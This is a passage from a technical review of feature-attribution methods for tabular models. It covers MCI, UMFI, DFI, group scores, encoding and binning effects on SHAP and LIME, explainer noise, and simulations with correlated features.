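- **Elimination:** removing other features never raises a feature's importance.
- **Minimalism:** of all the scores that satisfy the other two axioms, the correct one is the smallest.

The proof that only MCI satisfies the axioms starts with the subset S to which a feature adds the most, and removes everything except S and that feature. The marginal contribution axiom requires the feature's importance in this reduced dataset to be at least the amount it adds to S. The elimination axiom implies that restoring the removed features cannot lower this importance. The feature's importance in the full dataset is therefore at least the most it adds to any subset, and minimalism sets it equal to that amount.

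Elimination allows a new feature to raise an old one's score. In the earlier example, where the outcome is whether two coin flips differ, the first flip has an MCI of 0 when it is the only feature and 1 when the dataset also includes the second flip. Adding a duplicate feature therefore leaves MCI scores unchanged, but adding a feature that interacts with existing ones can raise them.

Catav and colleagues tested the MCI score on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients by adding three copies of the top-ranked gene. The gene ranked third by Shapley value moved to first, while the top of the MCI ranking stayed the same. However, a much simpler score, the predictive power of each gene alone, was just as stable and did as well as MCI at placing known cancer genes among the top ten. The genes in this dataset seem to interact little, so the test cannot show whether MCI's search over subsets is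 worth the computation, which for an exact search includes a model for every subset.

### Why MCI scores cannot be averaged over cases

MCI is a global score. Harel and colleagues prove that, unlike Shapley values, it cannot in general be computed for each case and then averaged. They show that three requirements cannot all hold: the value of a set of features over the whole dataset is the average of its values for single cases, a feature's global importance is the average of its importance in single cases, and importance satisfies the MCI axioms.

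Two patients are enough to show the conflict. (The numbers below correct an arithmetical slip in the paper's version.)

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(B) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(AB) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCI of B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The patients' scores average 1 for A and 1.5 for B, but the scores for the whole dataset are 0.5 and 1. A adds the most after B for patient 1 and on its own for patient 2. No single subset gives the largest gain for both patients, so the average of the two maxima is higher than the maximum of the average gains. Shapley values avoid this mismatch because they give each subset the same weight for every patient.

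The theorem means that an analyst cannot average the MCI scores for men and for women to get the scores for everyone. The analyst must instead average the values of v and take the maximum again. The theorem does not count against MCI as a global score.

### Removing dependence before scoring

MCI can give credit to features that are unrelated to the outcome. In the smoking example, gum chewing is the sum of smoking and earache, and cancer risk depends only on smoking, which nobody recorded. Gum chewing alone explains half of the variance in risk, and adding earache explains the rest. Earache, which is unrelated to cancer, therefore has a largest gain of a half.

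Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, avoid this with a score known as UMFI. The computation for one feature has three steps:

1. Transform all the other features so that they no longer depend on the chosen feature.
2. Train one model on the transformed features and another on the transformed features plus the chosen one.
3. Subtract the first model's predictive power from the second's.

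To score earache, the analyst subtracts from gum the part that earache predicts. This leaves smoking, which explains all of the risk, so adding earache doesn't improve the prediction. Earache therefore scores 0, as it would in a dataset without gum. Janssen and colleagues simulated a similar structure with four features, two of them unrelated to the outcome. Those two received more than half of the total importance under MCI and almost none under UMFI.

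The transformation must produce new features that are computed only from the old ones, are independent of the chosen feature, and together with it keep all the information about the outcome. Janssen and colleagues tried two methods. One keeps the residuals from a linear regression. The other uses optimal transport, which adjusts whole distributions, much as Adler and colleagues did when they removed information about sex from height.

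Under UMFI's redundancy axiom, adding a feature that is a function of the existing features must not change any existing feature's score. If the new feature is an exact copy of an existing one, the two must also have equal scores.

The ski shop example shows why this is a stronger guarantee than MCI's. Suppose height alone determines ski length, BMI is unrelated to height, and weight by itself explains 20 per cent of the variance in ski length. All the measurements are in logarithms, so their relations are linear. With height and weight in the dataset, weight has an MCI of 0.2. BMI can be calculated from height and weight, so adding it provides no new information, but it raises weight's MCI to 1. This happens because BMI explains none of the variance by itself, but together with weight it determines height. Weight's UMFI score is 0.2 with or without BMI.

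UMFI shares the elimination axiom with MCI. A third axiom requires a positive score for exactly those features that cause the outcome, result from it or share a cause with it. Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI satisfies all three axioms under these assumptions:

- The features and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution.
- Predictive power rises in proportion to mutual information, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the outcome.
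- Causal effects never cancel out exactly. (Only the third axiom needs this assumption.)

The redundancy axiom also holds for other distributions if the transformation meets its three conditions perfectly, which is hard to guarantee. On a hydrology dataset with strongly related features, both methods failed to remove the dependence, but Janssen and colleagues still judged the scores reasonably accurate.

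When v is the variance explained by a linear model, UMFI equals the variance the chosen feature would explain in a regression by itself, because the transformed features are uncorrelated with it. The score therefore does not depend on the rest of the dataset. UMFI's extra computation is useful only when features interact. In one simulation, two correlated features had an additional joint effect. UMFI ranked them above two features without this effect, while MCI scored all four about equally. MCI did not reflect the joint effect because each feature adds little to a subset that already contains its correlated partner.

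Janssen and colleagues also tested both methods on the 50 breast cancer genes after shuffling the values of the 40 that had no known link to the disease. Both methods gave credit to all ten unshuffled genes. UMFI with linear regression gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero, while MCI gave none of them a median of zero. This is probably because MCI's score is the largest of many noisy gains, which tends to be positive even when the true gain is zero. However, UMFI's scores varied more between repetitions, by about 42 per cent of their typical size compared with 7 per cent for MCI. UMFI's speed partly makes up for this, because an analyst can average many runs. It processed about 4,000 features in one hour, while exact MCI processed 19.

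### Scoring independent versions of the features

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (DFI; Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) transforms all the features at once. It replaces correlated features with independent ones, scores those, and maps the scores back to the original features. The model y = 2x₁ + x₂ from the previous section, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, illustrates the steps. Here the features are also assumed to follow a normal distribution.

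1. **Find independent features.** The independent features z₁ and z₂ that stay closest to the originals satisfy x₁ = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂ and x₂ = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂.
2. **Score them.** Substituting these into the model gives y = 2.236z₁ + 1.789z₂. The independent features account for 5.0 and 3.2 of the variance of y, which is 8.2.
3. **Carry the scores back.** Each original feature receives a share of each score equal to its squared coefficient on that z. For x₁ the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so its score is 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 4.64. For x₂ it is 0.2 × 5.0 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.56.

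The general formula replaces the squared coefficients with squared slopes, since the relation between the features may be curved:

DFI(l) = Σⱼ E[ Var(η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ) × (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)² ]

η(Z) is the expected outcome given the independent features, Z₋ⱼ is all of them except the j-th, and Sₗ is the expected value of original feature l given Z. The variance measures how much zⱼ matters, and the slope measures how strongly original feature l changes with zⱼ.

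In the linear example, the DFI scores equal the Shapley values of explained variance, so they sum to the explained variance. This equality always holds for a linear model with two normally distributed features. DFI therefore shares part of the duplicate problem. Adding an almost perfect copy of x₂ to the dataset lowers the score of x₁ from 4.64 to 3.66 and raises the combined score of x₂ and its copy from 3.56 to 4.54.

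In an example from Du and colleagues, two identical features each receive the full score instead of half. This happens because they set one independent feature equal to the shared information and make the other pure noise. Using the closest independent features, as in step 1, would give each copy half the score. The score therefore depends on the map between the original and the independent features.

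Du and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the map as part of the score's definition. By default they standardize the features and use entropic optimal transport. This method matches cases to independent normal values while keeping the total distance small, and it blurs the matching slightly so that the solution is unique. Two DFI charts are comparable only if they use the same distance, target distribution and amount of blurring.

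The scale used to record a feature also matters. Suppose the outcome is a normally distributed feature U, and the dataset also contains the standardized square of U. With U as the independent feature, the formula gives the square twice as much credit as U, although the square cannot predict whether U is positive or negative. The square gets more credit because it changes steeply at extreme values.

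DFI needs only one predictive model and one map, instead of a model for every subset of features. Its statistical theory also provides confidence intervals, though so far only for squared error and global scores.

### Treating related features as a unit

The group Shapley value treats related features as one player, but analysts often have only the features' separate scores and want to add them up. According to *groupShapley* (2021), this sum equals the group's conditional Shapley value when the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

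Under these conditions, v(S) is also a sum of separate parts, one for each group. A feature's gain depends only on which members of its own group are already present, so the members' gains add up to the group's total whatever order the features are added in. In the age and weight example, age's gain depends on whether weight is present, so the two weight columns' values summed to 5.33 instead of the group's 5.

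The Owen value divides a group's score among its members. It averages a feature's gains over only the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. For age (A), kilograms (B) and pounds (C), with B and C grouped, the permitted orders are ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. Kilograms add 4, 0, 6 and 0 in these orders, an average of 2.5, and pounds have the same average. Age gets 3, as it did before weight was duplicated.

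Age keeps its score of 3 only because the two weight columns form a group. A feature's score therefore depends on how the analyst groups the other features, so two charts are comparable only if they group all features the same way.

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a much cheaper group score called BlockCIR. It measures whether features and the model's output tend to move in the same direction:

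1. Subtract from each feature, and from the output, the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles.
2. For every case, multiply each feature in the group by the output.
3. Add up all these products to get N, and add up their absolute values to get D.
4. The score is ½(1 + N/D).

A score of 1 means that the features and the output always move together, 0 means that they always move in opposite directions, and 0.5 means that neither pattern is more common. The calculation uses only the data and the model's outputs, so it can score features that the model never received.

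Since N and D are both sums over the group's members, the group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores. A group containing weight in kilograms and weight in pounds therefore has the same score as either column, as it should. But averaging can cancel out scores on opposite sides of 0.5. In a model of poor kidney outcomes, creatinine should score well above 0.5 and eGFR well below it, because creatinine rises and eGFR falls as the kidneys fail. Together they could score about 0.5, the same as two irrelevant features.

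The average also depends on units. If two members score 0.9 and 0.5 and count equally, the group scores 0.7. Converting the higher-scoring member from metres to centimetres makes it count 100 times as much, and the group's score rises to almost 0.9. Sengupta and colleagues state that rescaling does not change group scores, but their formula guarantees this only if all members are rescaled by the same factor. Standardizing the features first would solve the problem.

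Every grouped score requires someone to choose the groups. Sengupta and colleagues suggest basing them on expert knowledge, clusters of correlated features, or the structure of the model. Du and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort 832 features into 14 biological groups in a study of HIV's resistance to an antibody. Expert groups are useful for comparing models because the analyst can fix them beforehand. Clusters computed separately for two datasets may differ, in which case the charts would again show different groups.

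### Passing credit back to shared raw inputs

When two models use different features computed from the same raw measurements, an analyst can treat each model and its preprocessing as a single function of the raw measurements and compute importance scores for those measurements instead of the features.

For the risk score 3·ln(BMI), this means using a function that takes weight and height, calculates BMI and then applies the model. The person of 90 kg and 1.70 m from the earlier example now has contributions of about 0.55 for weight and 0.17 for height, the same as in the model that takes those two features directly. If two pipelines compute the same function of the same raw inputs and use the same baseline in raw units, their marginal Shapley values match exactly, so no rule is needed to convert one chart into the other.

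The approach also helps when the predictions differ. An eGFR formula takes creatinine, age and sex, so an analyst can score the eGFR model over those three inputs and compare creatinine's score with its score in the creatinine model. Any difference then reflects how the two models respond to creatinine, age and sex, rather than which column each was given. The analyst needs the original measurements and the exact formula, which a hospital may not have stored with the eGFR values.

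Passing the finished scores back one step at a time is less reliable. In the drug dose example, the dose is 90 mg above the baseline, and the Shapley values are 9.8 mg for BMI, −2.5 mg for height and 82.7 mg for the rate in milligrams per kilogram. Splitting BMI's 9.8 mg between weight and height, in proportion to their Shapley shares of the change in BMI, gives totals of 7.4 mg for weight and −0.1 mg for height, and leaves the rate at 82.7 mg. Scoring the whole pipeline at once gives 7.5 mg for weight, 0 for height and 82.5 mg for the rate. Both sets of values sum to 90 mg but differ because BMI, height and the rate interact in the dose formula.

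Neither version solves the problem of correlated raw inputs. If the raw data contain both a nurse's and a patient's report of the patient's weight, the model can use either, and whichever report it uses gets the credit.

### Why no score can satisfy every axiom

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue for a "minimal axiom", under which a feature should score zero if and only if it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. They contrast this with the Shapley axioms, which fix the sum of the scores, and with Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman's "correlation-free" axiom, which requires that a feature's score not depend on how strongly it is correlated with the others.

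A small example shows how far apart these requirements are. Let y = x₁, and let x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and v is the variance explained:

| Score | x₂ as the only feature | x₁ when both are present | x₂ when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance lost by dropping the feature and refitting | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Squared coefficient | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
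| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| DFI with the closest independent features | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| MCI | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| UMFI | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |

All six scores agree when x₂ is the only feature. When x₁ is added, x₂ adds no information beyond x₁, so the minimal axiom requires the score of x₂ to fall from 0.64 to 0, but the elimination axiom of MCI and UMFI does not allow it to fall at all. Therefore, no score can satisfy both axioms, even when the features are not exact duplicates.

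Requiring scores to add up to a fixed total causes another conflict. If a feature with a score of 1 gains an exact copy, a method unaffected by duplication must give 1 to each, which adds up to 2, but the total must remain 1. The correlation-free axiom rules out the score of 0.36 for x₁ in the table's first row, because the same calculation would give 1 if the two features were uncorrelated.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the goal, but they would always require the minimal axiom. For house prices, they suggest that someone looking for unique contributions should discount floor area and number of rooms, which overlap, while someone interested in useful predictors should not. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know which blood test it can stop ordering should look at the loss from dropping each test. That score would mislead a researcher who wants to know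 which measurements track kidney disease, because creatinine and eGFR could both score close to zero.

They criticize DFI on the same grounds. It satisfies the minimal axiom for the independent features but not for the original ones, so it can give credit to irrelevant features, such as the 0.32 for x₂ in the table. Du and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is intended, since a high DFI score means that a feature carries predictive information, not that the model needs it.

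The minimal axiom is least convincing for exact duplicates, because it would give zero importance to both height in centimetres and height in inches, however important height is. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and recommend removing repeated features beforehand. But if two teams kept different copies, their charts would have different columns and would again be hard to compare.

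Their paper also shows that several methods with different names measure the same quantity under squared error, which is more encouraging for comparisons between studies. One method drops a feature and refits the model. Another keeps the model and replaces the feature's values with random ones that are consistent with the other features. If the models and the replacement values are accurate, replacement raises the error exactly twice as much as refitting does. An analyst can therefore halve the replacement score and compare the two directly, although the estimates from refitting tend to be noisier.

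| Method | What it keeps when features change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| MCI | Every score, when somebody adds a duplicate | Scores exceed the total and do not average over cases; an exact search needs a model for every subset |
| UMFI | Every score, when somebody adds a function of existing features | Needs complete removal of dependence; scores are noisier than MCI's |
| DFI | The total, for linear models with normally distributed features | Scores depend on the chosen map; duplicates can still take credit from other features |
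| Group Shapley value | The group's score, under reversible changes within the group | Gives one number per group; somebody must choose the groups |
| Owen value | The same group score, divided among its members | The division depends on the choice of columns |
| BlockCIR | A feature's score, when exact copies of it form a group | Opposite effects cancel; scores depend on units |
| Scores for raw inputs | The whole chart, if two pipelines compute the same function | Needs the raw data and formulas; gives no score to the computed features |
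| Loss from dropping a feature | A score of zero for features with no unique information | Exact duplicates all score zero |

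## Experiments that change how a feature is encoded

Someone must choose how to encode a feature before it can be scored. Age can be a number or an age band, race can have two categories or eight, and occupation can fill one column or fifteen. A reversible change of units can leave Shapley values unchanged, but binning ages or merging categories loses information, and splitting a category into columns changes the number of features being scored. Researchers have measured how much these choices affect attributions.

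### One-hot encoding and the sum of its columns

Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often replace a categorical feature with one column for each category (one-hot encoding). If the feature is occupation, a nurse has a 1 in the "nurse" column and a 0 in every other occupation column. This loses no information, but an explainer (the software that computes attributions) may now give occupation fifteen contributions, one for each column, instead of a single one. Analysts usually add them up. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this "a common misconception" about Shapley values, and Amoukou and colleagues also find it unjustified in general.

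The problem arises even when a feature has only two categories. Suppose a model outputs 1 for smokers who have worked with asbestos and 0 for everyone else. We want to explain its prediction for a smoker who has worked with asbestos, relative to a baseline person who has never smoked or worked with asbestos. If smoking is a single feature, smoking and asbestos each have a Shapley value of 1/2.

Now suppose smoking has two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". An explainer that computes marginal values switches the columns one at a time, so it needs the model's output for people with a 1 in both columns or in neither. No such people exist, and the model's output for them is an accident of training:

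| How the model recognizes a smoker | Smoking (sum of both columns) | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Yes" is 1 and "no" is 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Yes" is 1 or "no" is 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three models make the same prediction for every real person, yet the summed contribution of smoking ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

As with other groups of features, the sum of marginal Shapley values is always right if the category has its own term in the model, as in a logistic regression without interactions on the log-odds scale. For conditional values, the conditions in *groupShapley* also require the category to be independent of the other features. The sum can be right even when these conditions fail, as in the table's first row, but this is not guaranteed.

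Tree-based models usually contain interactions, so adding up the contributions of a categorical feature's encoded columns is risky. Amoukou and colleagues tested a model with a different linear formula for each of three categories. In one case, the sign of the categorical feature's summed contribution depended on whether they used one-hot encoding or dummy encoding, which leaves out one of the columns. The contributions of the numerical features also changed.

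The group Shapley value avoids the problem. An analyst who also wants a number for each column can use Owen values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* proves that the columns' Owen values add up to the original feature's marginal Shapley value. A simpler solution is to make the encoding step part of the model, so the explainer receives a single occupation feature and never creates a person with two occupations.

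### Retraining with binned ages and merged racial categories

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested binning and merging on two tasks, using 2018 census survey data from Virginia. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 8 features and 46,144 people. The other was to predict whether a person had public health insurance, with 16 features and 25,524 people. They used XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, one-hot encoded the categorical features, and added up the columns for race.

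In one set of experiments, they trained a new model for each encoding. For the income task, they divided age into bins of equal width or bins with about equal numbers of people. With more bins, age had a larger average contribution, ranked higher, and was the top feature for more people. This is to be expected, since a model whose only age input is whether somebody is under 50 cannot distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old.

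For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places. A shift of 20 places is impossible among eight features, so the ranking presumably listed every one-hot column separately. Many of those columns probably have tiny contributions, so age can pass many of them without its own contribution changing much.

Hwang and colleagues started with four race categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and considered six ways of merging them, four into two groups and two into three. When they retrained the income model with race encoded as one category against the rest, the average importance of race fell in every case. With White people against everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. With Asian people against everyone else, the average fell sharply. Yet among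 the few people for whom race was still the top feature, its average contribution was higher than before, which an average over the whole dataset does not show.

Some of these changes reflect how the new models make predictions. When a model cannot distinguish Black from Asian people, the race columns are less informative, and correlated features can take over some of their role. But merging four categories into two also halves the number of columns in the sum. In a model with interactions, that can change the summed contribution even if the predictions stay the same. Hwang and colleagues also did not compare the changes with the variation that retraining alone produces, so some of them may be unrelated to the encoding.

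### Binning the input of a frozen model

When a model is retrained on a new encoding, the model changes too. In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a model on the original data, froze it, and changed only the data they gave the explainer. For one person in the income data, they divided age into 12 equal-width bins and replaced the person's age with the median age in its bin. Age's contribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, presumably in log odds, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

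On the health insurance task, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal that merging dilutes. They present this as a result for a frozen model, but their formal description has the model trained on the transformed data. A near-zero score might be correct for a retrained model, which could not use the distinction between White and Black people, but a frozen model could still use it when making real decisions. Hwang and colleagues warn that such encoding choices could hide a model's reliance on a protected feature.

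Freezing the model seems to guarantee that only the encoding has changed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows why it does not. Let f be the frozen model, x the person, B the background data, and q the step that replaces an age with the midpoint of its bin. Kernel SHAP runs the model on mixtures of the person and background cases. The age in a mixture is always either the person's own or a background person's. Binning the ages before mixing therefore gives the same result as binning them afterwards, and so

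SHAP(f ∘ q, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B)).

The left side of the identity explains a model with a binning step, using the original person and background. The right side explains the original model, using a person and background whose ages have changed. Patel checked 12 people and found that the two sides were exactly equal.

For example, suppose a model adds 0.01 to the predicted probability for every year of age. The person is 40, and the background consists of two people aged 24 and 50, whose average age is 37. Age therefore contributes 0.01 × (40 − 37) = 0.03. Suppose the ages from 17 to 90 are then divided into three bins of equal width, and each age is replaced by the midpoint of its bin (29.2, 53.5 or 77.8). The person's age becomes 29.2, and the background ages become 29.2 and 53.5, with an average of 41.3. Age now contributes −0.12. The sign changes because the person's binned age is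 below the background average, whereas the original age was above it. The prediction also falls by 0.11.

Binning the inputs to a frozen model changes its effective input, even though its parameters stay the same. Patel concludes that no experiment of this design can separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the changed input. This also applies to the person whose age fell from first to fifth in the attribution ranking, since the model received the median age of a bin instead of the person's actual age. To isolate the effect of the encoding, an experiment needs to change the encoding without changing any real prediction. One-hot encoding can meet this condition, and in Amoukou and colleagues' example it was enough to change the attributions.

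### Comparing the change with the explainer's own noise

Explainers add random variation that is separate from the variation caused by retraining. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and Kernel SHAP often evaluates only a random sample of them. It may also draw its background cases at random, and LIME chooses its perturbations at random. A second run on the same model and the same person can therefore give different attributions.

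Patel measured the effect of binning against explainer noise. The model was a random forest trained on 32,561 people in UCI Adult, a 1994 US census dataset, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel froze the model and explained its predictions for 120 other people. The explainers received 12 named features because the one-hot encoding was part of the model. Patel binned age in six ways, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. LIME bins numerical features by default, so Patel turned this off to keep age unbinned in the comparison group.

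To measure the noise, Patel ran each explainer several times on the original ages and recorded how much age's attribution changed between runs. The table divides the median change from binning by this noise:

| Binning of age | SHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, 3 bins | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| Equal width, 5 bins | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
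| Equal width, 10 bins | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| Equal numbers, 3 bins | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| Equal numbers, 5 bins | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| Equal numbers, 10 bins | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

Changes in SHAP values exceeded the noise in all six conditions, while changes in LIME values did so in only two, both of which used three bins. The ratios of change to noise make the SHAP changes look larger than they are, because the noise was tiny. The ratio of 59 corresponds to a median change of about two percentage points in the predicted probability, and the ratio of 2.4 to less than a tenth of a point.

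LIME's ratios below 1 mean that somebody with one ordinary LIME chart for each encoding could not distinguish the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have had an effect, because Patel used the same random perturbations for the original and the binned ages, which removes most of the noise from that comparison, while the noise measurement compared runs with different perturbations.

They also do not show that LIME is more robust. SHAP contributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so any change in the prediction must appear in them, while the intercept of LIME's linear model can absorb it. The identity for SHAP also does not hold for LIME. LIME perturbs the original ages and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps, which may smooth the steps away. Noise may also mask an effect of similar size. Patel's experiment does not distinguish between these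 explanations.

The usual checks on a model would not have revealed the changes in the SHAP values. The forest's AUC was 0.914 with the original ages and never fell below 0.909 with binned ones. Depending on the binning, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had both an unchanged decision and a change in their SHAP value for age that was larger than 95 per cent of the noise measurements.

### Why the two studies differ on rankings

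Patel found that binning barely changed the ranking of features. For SHAP, the median Spearman correlation between a person's rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979 in every condition, where 1 means the order is identical. The median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was 100%. The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the shifts of up to 20 places that Hwang and colleagues reported.

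Hwang and colleagues reported how far age itself moved, including the most extreme cases, in a ranking that probably contained many one-hot columns. Patel reported a median correlation over all 12 named features. Such a correlation hardly reacts when a single feature moves:

| Change in a ranking of 12 features | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| One feature moves 1 place | 0.993 |
| One feature moves 2 places | 0.979 |
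| One feature moves from first to fifth | 0.930 |

Even after a fall like the one in the income data, most readers would take the remaining correlation as a sign of stability. In Patel's results, age moved by at least one place for 80 per cent of people when SHAP was used with three equal-width bins, but the median shift was zero with each of the other five binnings. So the person for whom age fell four places with 12 bins is probably not typical.

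The largest shifts in the 2025 study also came from retrained models. When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages and compared it with the original on 60 people, the median change in age's share of the total SHAP attribution was 2.0 per cent. With the frozen model and five bins, it was about half that. Retraining may therefore explain some of the gap between the studies, although the experiments also differ in data and model type.

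Explainer noise may account for some of it too. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used the Virginia income data, but with eight named features. They kept each model fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times per person, with a new random sample of 100 background cases each time. For one type of neural network, the top three features differed between two runs by more than a reference level in 24 per cent of comparisons. The researchers set this level by simulating random disturbances to a ranking. The noise was larger on a credit dataset with 10 features, where even the top feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons. No encoding changed between these runs. The figures do not carry over directly to the XGBoost models of the 2025 study, but they show why a shift in rank should be reported with a measurement of noise.

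They also suggest that Patel's noise measurement is too low for some purposes. Patel resampled the subsets of features but apparently kept the same 40 background people throughout. That works for comparing two charts that share a background. If two teams each draw their own background people, their charts will differ more, and the smallest effects in Patel's table might no longer be distinguishable from noise.

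*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports the opposite pattern from Patel's, with unstable rankings and apparently stable contributions. The thresholds explain much of the difference. The 2026 study counted a change in contributions only if it exceeded the typical distance between two randomly generated sets of attributions. By its formula, that distance is at least about 0.12 in units of probability for eight features, far above Patel's largest median change of 0.02. Rankings can change even when contributions hardly do, because a tiny shift can reorder two features with nearly equal contributions.

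In the 2026 study's two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, retraining generally changed the attributions more than resampling the background did. Resampling the background changed them more in the two datasets with about 45,000 people.

Some analysts reduce explainer noise by replacing the background sample with a small set of cluster averages. This made repeated runs agree more closely but also changed the baseline. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the reference level in 89 per cent of comparisons when cluster averages were used, and in 6 per cent when random samples of the same size were used.

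## Simulations and retraining experiments with correlated features

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula for the outcome, so they can check an attribution chart against it and add redundant features without changing the outcomes. Real data doesn't allow that check because nobody knows the true formula.

In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind. They drew two uncorrelated features with values between −1 and 1, computed a score from them, and used the score to give each case a yes-or-no label. They trained a small neural network on the two features and calculated its SHAP values. Then they added four columns, two random mixtures of the original features and two of pure noise. They kept the same cases, labels and training split, and the second network differed only in its wider input layer.

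Summing the parts of the new explanation did not restore the SHAP values of the original model. This can happen because the two features interact strongly, and sums of Shapley values can then change even when the predictions do not. The formula contains a cosine and a sine, but both barely vary over such small inputs, so the score is practically 1 + x₁x₂. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Barr and colleagues present it as contour plots without summary statistics. They also don't report retraining the two-feature network, which would have shown how much its SHAP values vary between training runs.

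In a companion experiment, Barr and colleagues kept two features but gave them a correlation of 0.5. The new network's SHAP values looked smaller than before, but when they explained the same network against the uncorrelated background data, the values looked like the original ones again. The network had learned nearly the same function. The values had shrunk because correlation moved cases into the regions where both features have the same sign, which raised the average prediction that serves as the baseline.

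### Ranking features against a known formula

Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, tested how well common explainability methods recover the true ranking of features. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where most pairs were weakly correlated and a few strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true ranking.

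They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, to each model. They repeated everything 500 times and measured the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings for the top ten features.

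With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes these methods unreliable. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares two settings rather than a range of correlations, and the few strongly correlated pairs may have caused most of the unreliability. It also doesn't separate the explainer's errors from the model's. A random forest that splits on a correlated substitute depends on that substitute, so a SHAP chart that ranks the substitute highly is correct for that forest. Linear regression is a useful check because, with 50,000 rows, it should recover the weights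 almost exactly unless some features are nearly duplicates. Its marginal SHAP scores rank features by weight times spread, so if the spreads are equal, correlation alone should hardly change the ranking.

In another simulation, with much stronger correlations, SHAP rankings agreed almost perfectly with the truth. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, arranged 50 features in ten groups of five and made the outcome depend on each group's average. They tuned and trained XGBoost models on 50 new datasets for each level of correlation. The SHAP ranking's agreement with the truth was 0.985 with uncorrelated features and 0.978 with a within-group correlation of 0.9.

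Much of the contrast comes from how true importance is defined. In the grouped simulation, all five members of a group have the same true importance by definition, so a model that arbitrarily favours one of them makes only a small error, which barely lowers the rank correlation. If every run put the ten groups in the right order but shuffled the members of each group at random, two runs would still have an average correlation of 0.990. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that tiny estimation differences between truly tied features reduce the correlation even when all the other features are in the right order. With ten groups of five, the highest possible correlation between estimated and true importances is therefore 0.995.

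### How much a retrained model's attributions change

For *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets. For each dataset, the networks used the same features and training data and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best, and these gave nearly the same output probabilities. Yet the most important features for the same case often differed between networks. The apparent severity of the disagreement depended on the measure. For gradient-based methods on the simpler tabular datasets, the attributions were close in size, but the lists of top features overlapped much less consistently.

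Retraining noise also depends on the type of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that, on elite football data, the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found much lower agreement. Their models predicted whether a shipment of medical goods would travel by air, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 38 of which were columns for destination countries. They trained each of six models 100 times, computed SHAP values for the first 20 runs of each, and compared all 190 pairs of those runs. Each run also used a new split of training and test data, so the figures reflect the effects of both the split and the seed.

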